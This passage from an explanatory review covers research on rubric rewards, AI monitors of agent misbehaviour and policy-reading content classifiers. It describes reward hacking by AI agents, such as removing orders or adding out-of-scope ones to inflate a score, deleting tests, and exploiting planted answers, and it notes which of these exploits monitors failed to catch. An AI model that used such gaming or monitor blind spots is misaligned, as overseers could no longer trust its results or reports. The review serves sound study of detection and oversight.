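| The same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |
| One overall rating with the whole list in view | 34.9 | 36.7 |

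The sum, the all-or-nothing groups and the overall rating all used the same criteria, so the results are good evidence that the rule for combining criteria matters. Shorter answers alone hardly helped. But the table does not show that groups are the best solution, because a single overall rating did just as well. Gunjal and colleagues also found this kind of implicit aggregation more effective than a sum. A single rating is harder to audit, though, whereas ProRubric leaves a separate verdict on each group.

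Even with ProRubric, appropriateness was 17 points below the untrained model's. The paper attributes this gap to ProRubric still adding points across groups, which lets success in one group make up for failure in another. Its own results count against that explanation, because appropriateness was no higher with a single group, where there is nothing to add. However, that version learned from a weaker signal, since all the answers to a prompt received the same reward in about two-thirds of cases. With the overall rating, which also involved no sum, appropriateness ended at almost the same level.

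More likely, the criteria still fail to penalise unrequested material, as Mahmoud and colleagues' account of incomplete rubrics would suggest. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. The failure clauses can address such a fault only if the model that writes them identifies it. Removing the clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

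To test how much room for gaming remained, the researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Under the sum, deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, while naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3. Under ProRubric, the deletion lowered the reward by 2.2 points and the naming raised it by 2.2, so replacing the key recommendation with a bare mention of a relevant item still would not reduce the reward.

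Training on added-up criteria helped in writing tasks, where it raised appropriateness by 16 points and two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model. Imitation is an alternative to designing a better reward. Training the medical model to imitate the example answers released with the rubrics raised appropriateness to 66.3, with coverage about as high as ProRubric's. In science, however, imitation lowered the GPQA-Diamond score from 41.1 to 36.0, while ProRubric raised it to 43.9.

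### Letting a program check what it can

A rubric reward also fails when the judge credits something that the answer does not contain. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLR3, a method for questions about images that reduces this risk by having a program check as many criteria as possible. For a question about the time on a clock, a language model copies the time from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. A judge handles criteria that need interpretation, such as whether an explanation means the same as a reference. A program could check 61% of the criteria in the judge's training data.

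RLR3 also labels criteria as essential or additional. An answer scores zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so meeting additional criteria cannot make up for a serious failure.

The method hides information from the judge instead of from the model it judges. The language model that copies out the time from the answer doesn't see the correct time, because it might copy that instead. It doesn't see the image either, because it might read the clock itself and attribute its own reading to the answer. To test these precautions, Yu and colleagues constructed faulty answers and measured how often the judge gave undeserved credit on a criterion.

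| Set-up | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Correct value visible | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

All four set-ups were about 95% accurate on ordinary answers, so a normal accuracy test would have given no reason to prefer one. They differed only on the kinds of answers that training might lead a model to produce.

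The full method still gave false credit for 18% of criteria on answers written to fool it. The rate was 21% for criteria that a program checked and 14% for those left to the judge. This does not show that programs are worse, because the two groups contain different criteria, and removing the program raised the overall rate. But the program relies on a language model to extract the value it checks, and the model can still extract a value that the answer never gave.

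Models trained with RLR3 scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher, averaged over 15 benchmarks, than models rewarded only for the correct final answer. RLR3 changes several things at once, so this result does not show how much the program contributed. The rubrics come from language models, and Yu and colleagues warn that such rubrics may leave out important reasoning steps, which the program then cannot check.

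### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a system that searches directly for those missing criteria. One language model, the attacker, tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault. If the answer gets full marks and a quality judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the faulty answer loses marks and a reviewer finds that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row produce no accepted change.

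In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric checks the location too.

The researchers measured rubric quality by how often the better of two answers scored higher, across nine sets of pairs. Rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt were right 70.1% of the time, the best competing method reached 74.0%, and RubricArmor reached 77.1%. When the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out faulty answers, accuracy fell to 71.7%, perhaps because some of the resulting repairs penalised good answers. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so most of the improvement there came from better criteria rather than more of them.

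The researchers then trained three small models with the rubrics and compared their answers with a baseline model's on AlpacaEval, correcting for length.

| Model | Before training | Trained with one-attempt rubrics | Trained with RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.4% |

These win rates suggest that repaired rubrics give a better reward, though the advantage was small for the strongest model. The win rates are only indirect evidence about gaming, because the researchers did not track whether the reward kept rising after the answers stopped improving.

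The search also misses some gaming, because it counts an attack only if the faulty answer gets full marks. A model in training can benefit from any trade that raises its score, such as giving up one difficult criterion to meet two easy ones. RubricArmor weights all criteria equally and adds them up, so it does nothing to prevent such trades.

The quality judge is less independent than its role suggests because, in the main experiments, the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attacked the rubric, confirmed the faults, made the repairs and reviewed them. It can easily recognise that Paris is not in Asia, but if it misclassified a dangerous drug dose as safe, it would be unlikely to use that dose in an attack, and the repaired rubric could still give full marks to an answer that recommended it.

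## Do written criteria help a judge catch misbehaviour?

When an AI judge serves as a monitor, its developer can define misbehaviour in the prompt or simply ask whether anything looks wrong. A definition should reduce false alarms, because it can separate cheating from clumsy work. It also makes flags easier to check, since a reviewer can look for a specific act, such as deleting a failing test, rather than having only a vague comment like "this seems suspicious". But a monitor that keeps to its definition will miss any misbehaviour the developer did not think of.

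*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) illustrates how written criteria help people check a judge's verdicts. Its judges used narrow written rubrics for three ways in which an agent might overstep. A person then applied each rubric to ten transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts. For two of the rubrics, the person and the judge agreed on every case that the person could decide. For the third, they agreed on 7 of 10. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the person, who seems to have excused minor instances although the rubric made no exception for them. The rubric could also be at fault for not mentioning minor instances. In either case, the written rule made it clear that the disagreement was about whether minor instances count.

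### How much must the list cover?

A hypothetical example shows when a definition catches more. Suppose that a monitor with a definition catches 90% of the faults on its list and none of the others, while a monitor with an open question catches 65% of both. If p is the share of faults that the list covers, the definition catches more when

0.90 × p > 0.65, so p > 0.72

If the list covers 80% of faults, a judge given the definition catches 72% of all faults, compared with 65% for a judge asked the open question. If the list covers 60%, the judge given the definition catches only 54%.

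False alarms can change which monitor is the better choice. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them are misbehaviour, and the list covers 60 of those 100. Suppose the monitor with the definition wrongly flags 1% of innocent actions, and the monitor with the open question wrongly flags 5%.

| Monitor | Misbehaviour caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
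| Definition | 54 | 99 | 35% |
| Open question | 65 | 495 | 12% |

A reviewer with time to read only 150 flags would find far more misbehaviour with the definition, although the open question catches more in total. A developer can also run both monitors. If their misses are independent, together they catch about 84 of the 100 cases, but the reviewer has to read through at least 495 false alarms.

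Nobody knows p, because counting the unlisted faults would require finding them first. p can also fall over time, because a rubric with gaps can steer a model in training towards whatever it leaves out. A list of known exploits can do the same. More generally, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how well it works when a model trains against it.

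### Defining manipulation by action or by effect

A definition of misbehaviour can list actions or describe the effect that makes an action wrong. The second kind should also cover exploits that nobody has listed. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tried both kinds on a simulated office task. An agent had to match four customer orders to delivery records and submit a report. It could see a score equal to the share of orders in its report marked complete. The software let the agent remove orders from the report and mark orders complete itself, so it could raise the score without doing the work.

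The score alone cannot separate cheating from honest failure. In an illustration with six orders, one agent finishes three and removes the other three from its report, for a score of 3/3. Another records all six and also scores 100%, although two have wrong quantities and a third lacks evidence. To label such cases, Kezendirane replayed each run, reversed any manipulation and recalculated the score. Restoring the removed orders lowers the first agent's score to 3/6, while the second agent's score stays at 100% because it manipulated nothing.

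One monitor prompt listed two forbidden actions: removing required orders from the report, and marking an order complete before recording a result based on its own delivery records. It stated that nothing else counted as manipulation. The other prompt defined manipulation as raising the visible score without corresponding real progress, and gave the same two actions as examples. Both stated that honest mistakes were not manipulation.

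The monitors judged 60 runs, including 14 attempts to manipulate the score and 35 honest failures, all by a small agent. The small monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, completed 2 of 10 trial runs of the office task itself, while the other, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, completed 9 of 10. A simple program that checked for the two forbidden actions served as a reference. The AUC in the table measures how well a monitor distinguishes manipulation attempts from honest failures whose score was higher than their real progress.

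| Monitor | Definition | Attempts caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small monitor | Listed actions | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Small monitor | Effect | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gemini | Listed actions | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Gemini | Effect | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Program | Listed actions | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

Changing the prompt mostly changed how readily the small monitor raised an alarm. The monitor barely got better at separating cheating from failure, as the similar AUCs show. With either prompt, Gemini separated the two better than the small monitor did. The effect definition made Gemini catch more attempts and the small monitor catch fewer, so a developer who tunes a definition on one monitor cannot assume it will work the same way on another.

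The sample is so small that one attempt changes the catch rate by 7 points, and the 95% interval for Gemini's AUC of 0.80 runs from 0.66 to 0.93. The prompts also differed in format. With the listed actions, the monitor filled in a checklist before giving a score. With the effect prompt, it judged separately whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had manipulated the score. Either of these format differences could have caused the change in verdicts.

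The main comparison also lacks a prompt without a definition, so it can't measure the benefit of having one. The only evidence comes from a pilot in which the small monitor had to decide, without any definition, whether the agent had pursued the task or manipulated the score. It returned the same suspicion score of 0.8 in all 90 judgments, which flagged every run. With the listed actions, in a later check, it flagged 14 of 25 innocent runs and all five manipulation attempts. The definition probably reduced false alarms, but the two tests used different runs, and Gemini never received the prompt without a definition.

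The small monitor still raised many false alarms when it was given a clear definition. In a larger study with a different agent, the monitor had the list of forbidden actions but flagged 39 of 113 runs in which the agent did everything correctly. It also flagged 77 of 162 honest failures. In nearly all of those failures, the visible score was lower than the agent's real progress, so an inflated score cannot explain the flags.

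Giving the monitors more evidence did not help either. In some tests, they received a summary of how each action had changed the report, along with the full log of actions. With the listed actions, the summary raised the small monitor's catches from 10 to 13, but it also raised its false alarms on honest failures from 10 to 20. Gemini caught fewer attempts with the summary.

### An exploit that nobody had listed

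The most informative test used a third way to raise the score, which neither prompt mentioned. An agent that has correctly finished two of its four orders scores 2/4. If it then adds and finishes two orders from outside the task, its score rises to 4/6, although two of the required orders remain unfinished. Kezendirane calls this scope padding.

Gemini flagged none of five such runs under either prompt. In 16 of its 20 judgments, it correctly described the extra work but classified the run as an incomplete task. The prompt that listed actions required that verdict because it excluded anything not on the list. The effect definition was supposed to cover new exploits, so its failure is more surprising.

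Kezendirane then repeated the test with 25 new padding runs and 25 honest failures that also left two required orders unfinished. The table shows some of the results.

| Monitor | Padding runs flagged (of 25) | Honest failures flagged (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, effect definition, action log | 0 | 7 |
| Small monitor, action log | 25 | 0 |
| Small monitor, action log and summary of changes | 25 | 15 |
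| Program | 0 | 0 |

Gemini also flagged none of the padding runs with the other prompt or with the summary of changes. The small monitor appears to have performed perfectly with only the log, but all 25 of its explanations were false. They described the agent as removing required orders, when it had added extra ones. The monitor seems to have detected a change to the report and matched it to the most similar action in its instructions. Its flags would still have drawn a reviewer's attention to the right runs. But a reviewer who checked the stated reason would find that no order had been removed and might dismiss a correct flag.

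Gemini's failure is partly due to the prompt's wording. The definition of effect refers to "real progress" without specifying on what. The agent had processed the extra orders correctly, so a reader could say it had made real progress, though not on the task. A prompt that mentioned progress on the required orders might have produced different verdicts. Kezendirane suggests asking the monitor to recalculate the score without the suspicious action, which is how the labels were made, but nobody has tested this.

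All the padding runs came from one scripted procedure, and the test included only one strong monitor, with its reasoning set to the minimum. The result shows that an effect definition can fail on a new exploit, but not how often. A developer could reasonably combine the program with Gemini, since together they caught all 14 known attempts and flagged only one honest failure, but neither would have caught the padding.

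### False alarms from an unwritten rule

A monitor can also flag things that its instructions never prohibited. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, found a clear case in a company's software that turned questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. GPT-4o-mini checked whether each query faithfully answered its question. An unfaithful query is an error, not misbehaviour, but the check involves the same trade-off between missed faults and false alarms.

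Two of the researchers labelled 234 queries, most of which the judge had flagged. They considered 42 faulty and 192 faithful, but the judge had flagged 148 of the faithful ones. About two-thirds of these false alarms came from the judge treating valid income codes as invalid. The database recorded income grades as A to E, with "z" for people who had not given one. The judge often flagged a query when "E" or "z" appeared in a preview of the results, although both codes were legitimate and no instruction required excluding them.

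The researchers tried four changes to the prompt.

| Prompt | Faithful queries wrongly flagged | Faulty queries missed | Kappa with the human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 14% | 0.04 |
| Explicit rubric | 11% | 58% | 0.33 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4% | 71% | 0.32 |
| Variant labelled "strict" | 7% | 74% | 0.23 |
| No preview of the results | 7% | 60% | 0.37 |

The rubric mostly stopped the judge from applying the unwritten rule about grades. It corrected 87 of the 96 false alarms of that kind with a readable verdict. But the judge now missed about 24 of the 42 faulty queries, up from 6. The other changes had the same effect, so the loss is not specific to rubrics. Removing the preview worked slightly better than any added instruction, perhaps because the judge could no longer see the codes that had triggered the false alarms.

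Replacing the judge helped much more. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4-mini wrongly flagged 5% of faithful queries and missed 36% of faulty ones, fewer errors of both kinds than GPT-4o-mini made with the rubric. Its kappa was 0.63. Qwen3.6-27B, which the company could run on its own machines, reached 0.72. As in Kezendirane's experiment, changing the prompt mainly exchanged one kind of error for the other, and a better model reduced both.

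The researchers chose disputed cases, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. On 200 queries selected at random, the original judge had a kappa of 0.42 and Qwen3.6-27B had 0.94. The researchers also tested only one rubric, and a better one might have missed fewer faults.

Developers commonly refine a monitor's rubric by reading the cases it flags. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes this process for rubrics on coding agents' misbehaviour, including one on overselling their work. The researchers applied the rubrics to 100 runs, spot-checked the cases the judge called severe and rewrote the rubrics. They later added a second model, which had to make the best case that the behaviour was absent before deciding whether to overturn a severe flag.

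This procedure is good at finding false alarms, but it can't find runs the judge wrongly passed. If developers improve a rubric only by reading flags, it will tend to become narrower, and they won't see what it has started to miss. The researchers partly guarded against this by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on a small set of transcripts.

### Comparing one transcript with others

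A monitor can also compare several transcripts and look for unusual behaviour, which might reveal an exploit that no definition it was given covers. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this on TRACE, a set of 517 coding transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 and checked by people. About half contain reward hacking, with 54 kinds represented.

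The monitor's prompt defined reward hacking as exploiting the evaluation instead of solving the intended problem, and listed four examples, such as deleting tests. It did not include the 54 kinds of reward hacking. The best monitor, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it received them in groups.

Deshpande and colleagues call this score the detection rate, and in places they treat 63% as the share of hacks caught. But the score is macro-F1, which also depends on the verdicts on honest transcripts. On an evenly divided set, flagging at random would score about 50%. A score of 45% therefore probably means the monitor missed most hacks and raised few false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 clearly behaved this way on single transcripts, where every flag it raised was correct but it missed a large share of the hacks.

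Part of the gain from comparison may come from the prompt. The published prompt instructs the monitor to compare transcripts and identify outliers, which makes little sense when there is only one transcript. A monitor that follows the instruction literally has a reason to flag nothing. A fairer test would use a separate prompt written for single transcripts.

Comparison also depends on the mix of transcripts in the group. The monitors identified the kind of hack more accurately as the share of honest transcripts rose from 25% to 90%. An exploit no longer looks unusual if most of the transcripts contain it. This would limit the method late in training, when a successful exploit may appear in nearly every answer.

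The monitors also applied exceptions that were not in the definition. If the user in a transcript had accepted the agent's work, monitors often treated that as proof that the work was honest, even when the user had failed to notice the hack. They were similarly lenient when the agent admitted that its code was inefficient. They often classified very poor solutions as bad engineering instead of reward hacking, and a more explicit prompt did not change this.

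The judges were best at recognising mechanical exploits, such as altered tests, and worst at recognising exploits that require understanding what the user wanted, such as padding code with comments to make it look well documented. This fits the worry that written criteria don't cover every exploit, because the prompt's examples include altering tests but not padding. However, the researchers did not vary the examples, so subtle exploits may just be harder to recognise.

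### How far one prompt can go

AI judges did much better in other experiments. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an AI judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous reward hacking on contest programming problems. Adding held-out tests, which the agent could not see, improved detection only slightly.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) combined several public datasets and used the same prompt to ask six models for the probability that an answer was reward hacking. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest AUC, 0.962. At the same threshold, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35%, even though they had the same prompt.

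The high average also hides weaker results on agent transcripts. Of the monitors tested on all the data, the four strongest were 11 to 16 points less accurate on TRACE and MALT, two datasets in which agents use tools over many steps, than on the rest. The share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. These transcripts are longer, but they also contain different tasks and exploits, so the comparison cannot identify the cause. It suggests that results on short answers overestimate how well a monitor will supervise an agent.

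Quan and colleagues' results also support the suspicion about Deshpande and colleagues' prompt. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged TRACE and MALT transcripts one at a time and was right on 82.5% of them. Even if it made no errors on MALT, it must have been right on about 68% of the TRACE transcripts, which would correspond to a macro-F1 of around 65% or more. The larger Gemini 3 Pro scored below 37% in Deshpande and colleagues' test of single transcripts, so something other than the lack of comparison must have lowered the monitors' scores there.

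Because RH-Detect kept the prompt fixed, it cannot show whether a different definition would help. It did test an alternative to definitions, training a monitor on labelled examples. Quan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on five datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The average AUC rose from 0.859 to 0.895. The largest gain was 0.239, but on one dataset the AUC fell by 0.140, so examples can also fail to cover new cases. When the researchers trained the model on free-form answers and tested it on multiple-choice ones, or the reverse, it did no better than chance.

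### When the reasoning looks honest

A definition can help only if the monitor sees evidence of the behaviour. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) studied models that reach an answer by a shortcut but write reasoning that looks normal. In one experiment, they placed the correct answer to a maths problem before the question, where it looked like a problem number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number as correct. Models trained with these loopholes learned to use them.

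The monitor read the problem and the model's response with a rubric of six questions, such as whether the response reasoned logically step by step and whether it used information that was not in the problem. It then labelled the response genuine, hacking or unclear. The researchers scored the monitor by F1, which combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of hacks caught.

In one set of tests with a small model, the rubric-guided monitor's F1 levelled off at about 0.7 on maths and stayed below 0.1 on code. In the maths experiment, the rubric's question about outside information did not cover the planted loophole, because the answer was in the prompt. The monitor relied mostly on logical errors in the reasoning, which are a poor sign of cheating because models that aren't cheating make them too.

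Wang, Joshi and colleagues propose a measure for detecting shortcuts without a list of known exploits. They cut off the model's reasoning at several points, make it answer immediately each time and record the average reward. They then plot reward against the share of the reasoning used and calculate the area under the curve. If a model earns 0.9 of the reward with none, a quarter or half of its reasoning, and the full reward with three-quarters or all of it, the area is about 0.94. If another model earns 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 at the same points, the area is about 0.33. The first model hardly needed its reasoning, which suggests a shortcut. They treat an area as suspicious if it is above the average for the model before training.

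In the same tests, this measure reached an F1 of nearly 1 on maths and about 0.6 on code. It doesn't need a definition of cheating, but it assumes that cheating takes less effort than solving the problem. That was true here because the researchers designed the loopholes to be easier than the problems, but the measure might miss an exploit that takes a lot of work. It also flags low effort without identifying what the model did, so a reviewer still has to find the exploit.

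The researchers therefore sorted responses into two groups by effort and asked a language model what distinguished them, and it correctly identified the planted answers. But the published prompt had already mentioned that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, so this is weak evidence that the method would uncover an unknown loophole. The monitor's six-question rubric was not enough, but the study did not test the monitor without it, so it does not show whether the rubric made the monitor better or worse.

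### Published definitions in Petri and Bloom

Some tools search for misbehaviour before a model is released, instead of monitoring it in use. One is Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025. In Petri, an auditor model converses with the model under test, playing the user and simulating the tested model's tools. Another model then judges the transcript. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI company.

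According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the judge has 38 built-in dimensions. It scores each from 1 to 10 and cites particular messages in a written justification. Users can read the definitions, choose among them or write their own. Some dimensions are narrow, such as whether the model flatters the user unprompted. One, named "concerning", covers anything "concretely concerning or dangerous". It works much like an open question, so the judge can report faults that Petri's designers did not list. But readers are more likely to disagree about what is concerning than about whether a model flattered someone.

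Several judges can apply the same dimensions. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 scenarios with every model under test. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then judged all 362 transcripts for each model.

Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because absolute scores depend on how many scenarios give a model the chance to misbehave. For example, when Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic without changing the definition of the behaviour, several models scored lower for taking drastic steps that nobody had requested. Transcripts suggested that the temptations had become less obvious and some models had missed them. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* also advises users to compare runs, since judges are better calibrated on some dimensions than others.

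*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) tested Petri's dimensions without human labels. It compared ordinary models with versions altered to remove their safety behaviour, and required a useful dimension to pass three checks:

- its scores had to separate the two kinds of model;
- the model under test had to account for most of the variation in scores, with little due to the choice of auditor or judge;
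- the scores had to be stable when the researchers repeated the audit.

The "concerning" dimension passed all three, with an AUC above 0.99. Some others also passed, and the rest failed either because they measured something unrelated to safety or because the behaviour never appeared. A dimension that fails here may still be useful for another purpose. A measure of flattery, for example, could fail because removing a model's safety behaviour does not necessarily make it more flattering. Passing is also fairly easy, because a model without its safety behaviour is very different from an ordinary one. A high AUC therefore does not show that the judge can detect subtle misbehaviour, or that a person would agree with its verdict on a particular transcript.

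Bloom, a companion tool, starts from a researcher's description of one behaviour. It generates scenarios designed to bring that behaviour out, then measures how often it occurs and how severe it is. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used the tool to compare 16 models on four behaviours. They report that its scores correlate strongly with their own hand labels and reliably separate ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave.

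The hand labels make this a more direct test of the judge than the comparison of altered models, although the tool's developers did the labelling. A researcher can use Petri to look for unexpected behaviour, write a definition of any that turns up, and then use Bloom to measure how common it is.

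## Does a written policy detect harmful content better than learned examples?

A content classifier is a model that decides whether a message breaks a set of rules. One kind, a monitor that reads a written definition for every case, uses explicit criteria. The older kind is trained on messages that people have already labelled. Its criteria are implicit in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, even if the people who labelled the messages followed a written policy.

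### One message, two classifiers

Suppose a gaming forum removes posts that promote or explain cheating but allows warnings about it. A user writes, "Someone here is selling a wallhack. My friend got banned within a day, so don't bother." (A wallhack lets a player see through walls.)

A policy-reading classifier receives the policy and the post together. If a post warns about cheating software, the classifier can identify the subject, check whether the post promotes or explains the software, find the policy's exception for warnings, and return "allowed" with its reasons.

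A trained classifier receives only the post. Training has adjusted its weights until its scores fit the labels that moderators gave to several thousand posts, marking each as allowed or forbidden. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from the labels. This post shares words with both advertisements for cheats and warnings about them. If the labelled posts included few warnings, the classifier might give it a score of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a forum with a threshold of 0.5 would remove it.

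The forum then decides that warnings about cheats also advertise them, and bans the warnings. With the policy reader, the forum deletes the exception from its policy, and the next verdict can follow the new rule. With the trained classifier, moderators must find the warnings they had labelled as allowed, relabel them, probably collect more, and retrain the classifier. The forum needs some posts labelled under the new rule to check that either system applies it.

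### The tests of gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as two open-weight models that apply a policy the developer supplies. They follow the design of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. This training still uses labelled examples, but to teach the model how to apply whichever policy it is given.

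OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. In the first, the model received several policies at once and had to classify each text correctly under all of them. The other two, scored by F1, used a 2022 moderation dataset and ToxicChat, a set of users' messages to a chatbot.

| Model | Correct under every policy | 2022 dataset (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
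|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before the extra training | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The first column understates how accurate the models are on each policy, because an error on any policy fails the whole text. If there were five policies and errors on them were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%. The extra training added 12 to 14 points on this test but only 3 to 4 on the others, so it helped most when the model had to distinguish between several policies.

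For ToxicChat, OpenAI wrote a short prompt based on its own policies, but other people had labelled the messages. Some of the errors may therefore come from differences between OpenAI's standard and the labellers', rather than from misreadings of the prompt.

The table includes no traditional classifier trained on labelled content. OpenAI says, without giving figures, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be preferable for more complex risks. It also recommends policy reading for highly nuanced subjects that small classifiers handle poorly. These recommendations are compatible if the choice depends mainly on how much good training data a developer has, since policy reading is most useful before anyone has collected that data.

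An independent test gives mixed support for written policies. *BELLS-O* (2026) used 100 harmful exchanges in each of 11 categories. On average, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b detected 89% of them, while Qwen3Guard, a smaller classifier trained on fixed safety categories, detected 95% in its strict setting. The difference was largest for sexual content, at 81% against 100%. But a classifier that flagged everything would detect 100%, so judging which model is better also requires their false alarm rates.

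### Training a model to read new policies

A company may want to enforce rules that no safety dataset covers, such as "Do not give discounts". Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, trained models for this purpose on conversations paired with 40,000 different policies. They tested the models on 543 conversations with rules that had not appeared in training. DynaGuard's 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 73.1%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.1% for LlamaGuard3, a classifier built around fixed categories. On six ordinary safety benchmarks, DynaGuard averaged 81.1% and LlamaGuard3 averaged 72.1%.

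A smaller experiment with one model, Qwen3-4B, separates the effects of the training data. WildGuard is one of the safety benchmarks.

| Training data | WildGuard (F1) | New policies (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 26.7% |
| Safety examples | 79.6% | 33.3% |
| Examples under many policies | 68.0% | 75.4% |
| Both kinds, with more examples in total | 74.5% | 71.8% |

Training on labelled safety examples made the model good at recognising familiar harms but hardly improved its ability to apply an unfamiliar rule. Training on many policies helped more with unfamiliar rules and less with familiar harms. This is fairly good evidence of a trade-off between specialising and adapting, although the researchers designed the test of new policies alongside the training data, which probably favours their method.

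A classifier may ignore a policy added to its prompt. *SingGuard* (2026) attributes this to training on one set of categories, which can teach a model to associate certain wording with "unsafe" and return the same verdict whatever the policy allows. SingGuard's training data include the same content under different policies, with the correct label changing accordingly, so the model cannot rely on wording alone.

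Step-by-step reasoning is a less reliable remedy. It raised DynaGuard's F1 on new policies by only 0.6 points, from 72.5% to 73.1%. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) tests another classifier that accepts custom policies. Reasoning raised that classifier's F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 on a game policy but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 on a film policy.

### The same posts, with a policy or with past decisions

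*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, using 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two researchers labelled each post under Bluesky's rules, and a third settled disagreements. General-purpose models then judged the posts using either a policy of about 3,000 words or past moderation decisions (ten for each type of violation, plus ten safe posts). The table gives F1 on 1,000 randomly chosen posts, with examples chosen as the most typical of each violation.

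| Model | Written policy | Past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Only about 27 of these posts (2.7%) were harmful, too few for any of the differences to mean much. The difference in cost is clearer. Including past decisions made judging 2.7 times as expensive with Gemini and 32 times as expensive with GPT-5.6, because the model had to process their images each time.

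The past decisions may also have been at a disadvantage because they came from Bluesky's moderation service, and the researchers considered 16% of a sample of the posts it had moderated to be harmless. The examples therefore conveyed a somewhat different standard from the one used for scoring. Bluesky's detailed moderation rules are secret, so for the written policy the researchers used the published rules of Hive, the company whose software assigns some of Bluesky's labels. Adding these rules to short definitions still roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

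This experiment put the examples in the prompt, so it does not test a standard learned in training. Majumdar and colleagues came closer to such a test with Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on its own safety categories. On the random posts, it had an F1 of 0.14 with those categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model it came from reached 0.44. Shieldstral, a classifier trained to accept different policies, also did worse than its general counterpart. It flagged 34% of the random posts and had an F1 of 0.13, compared with 0.35 for the general model.

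But neither classifier had learned from Bluesky's decisions. A fair test of OpenAI's remark about dedicated classifiers would be to train one on tens of thousands of those decisions and compare it, on new posts, with a model that reads the written policy.

### A constitution as the source of examples

Anthropic combines written policy and learned examples to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its classifiers learn from examples derived from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

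Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the procedure:

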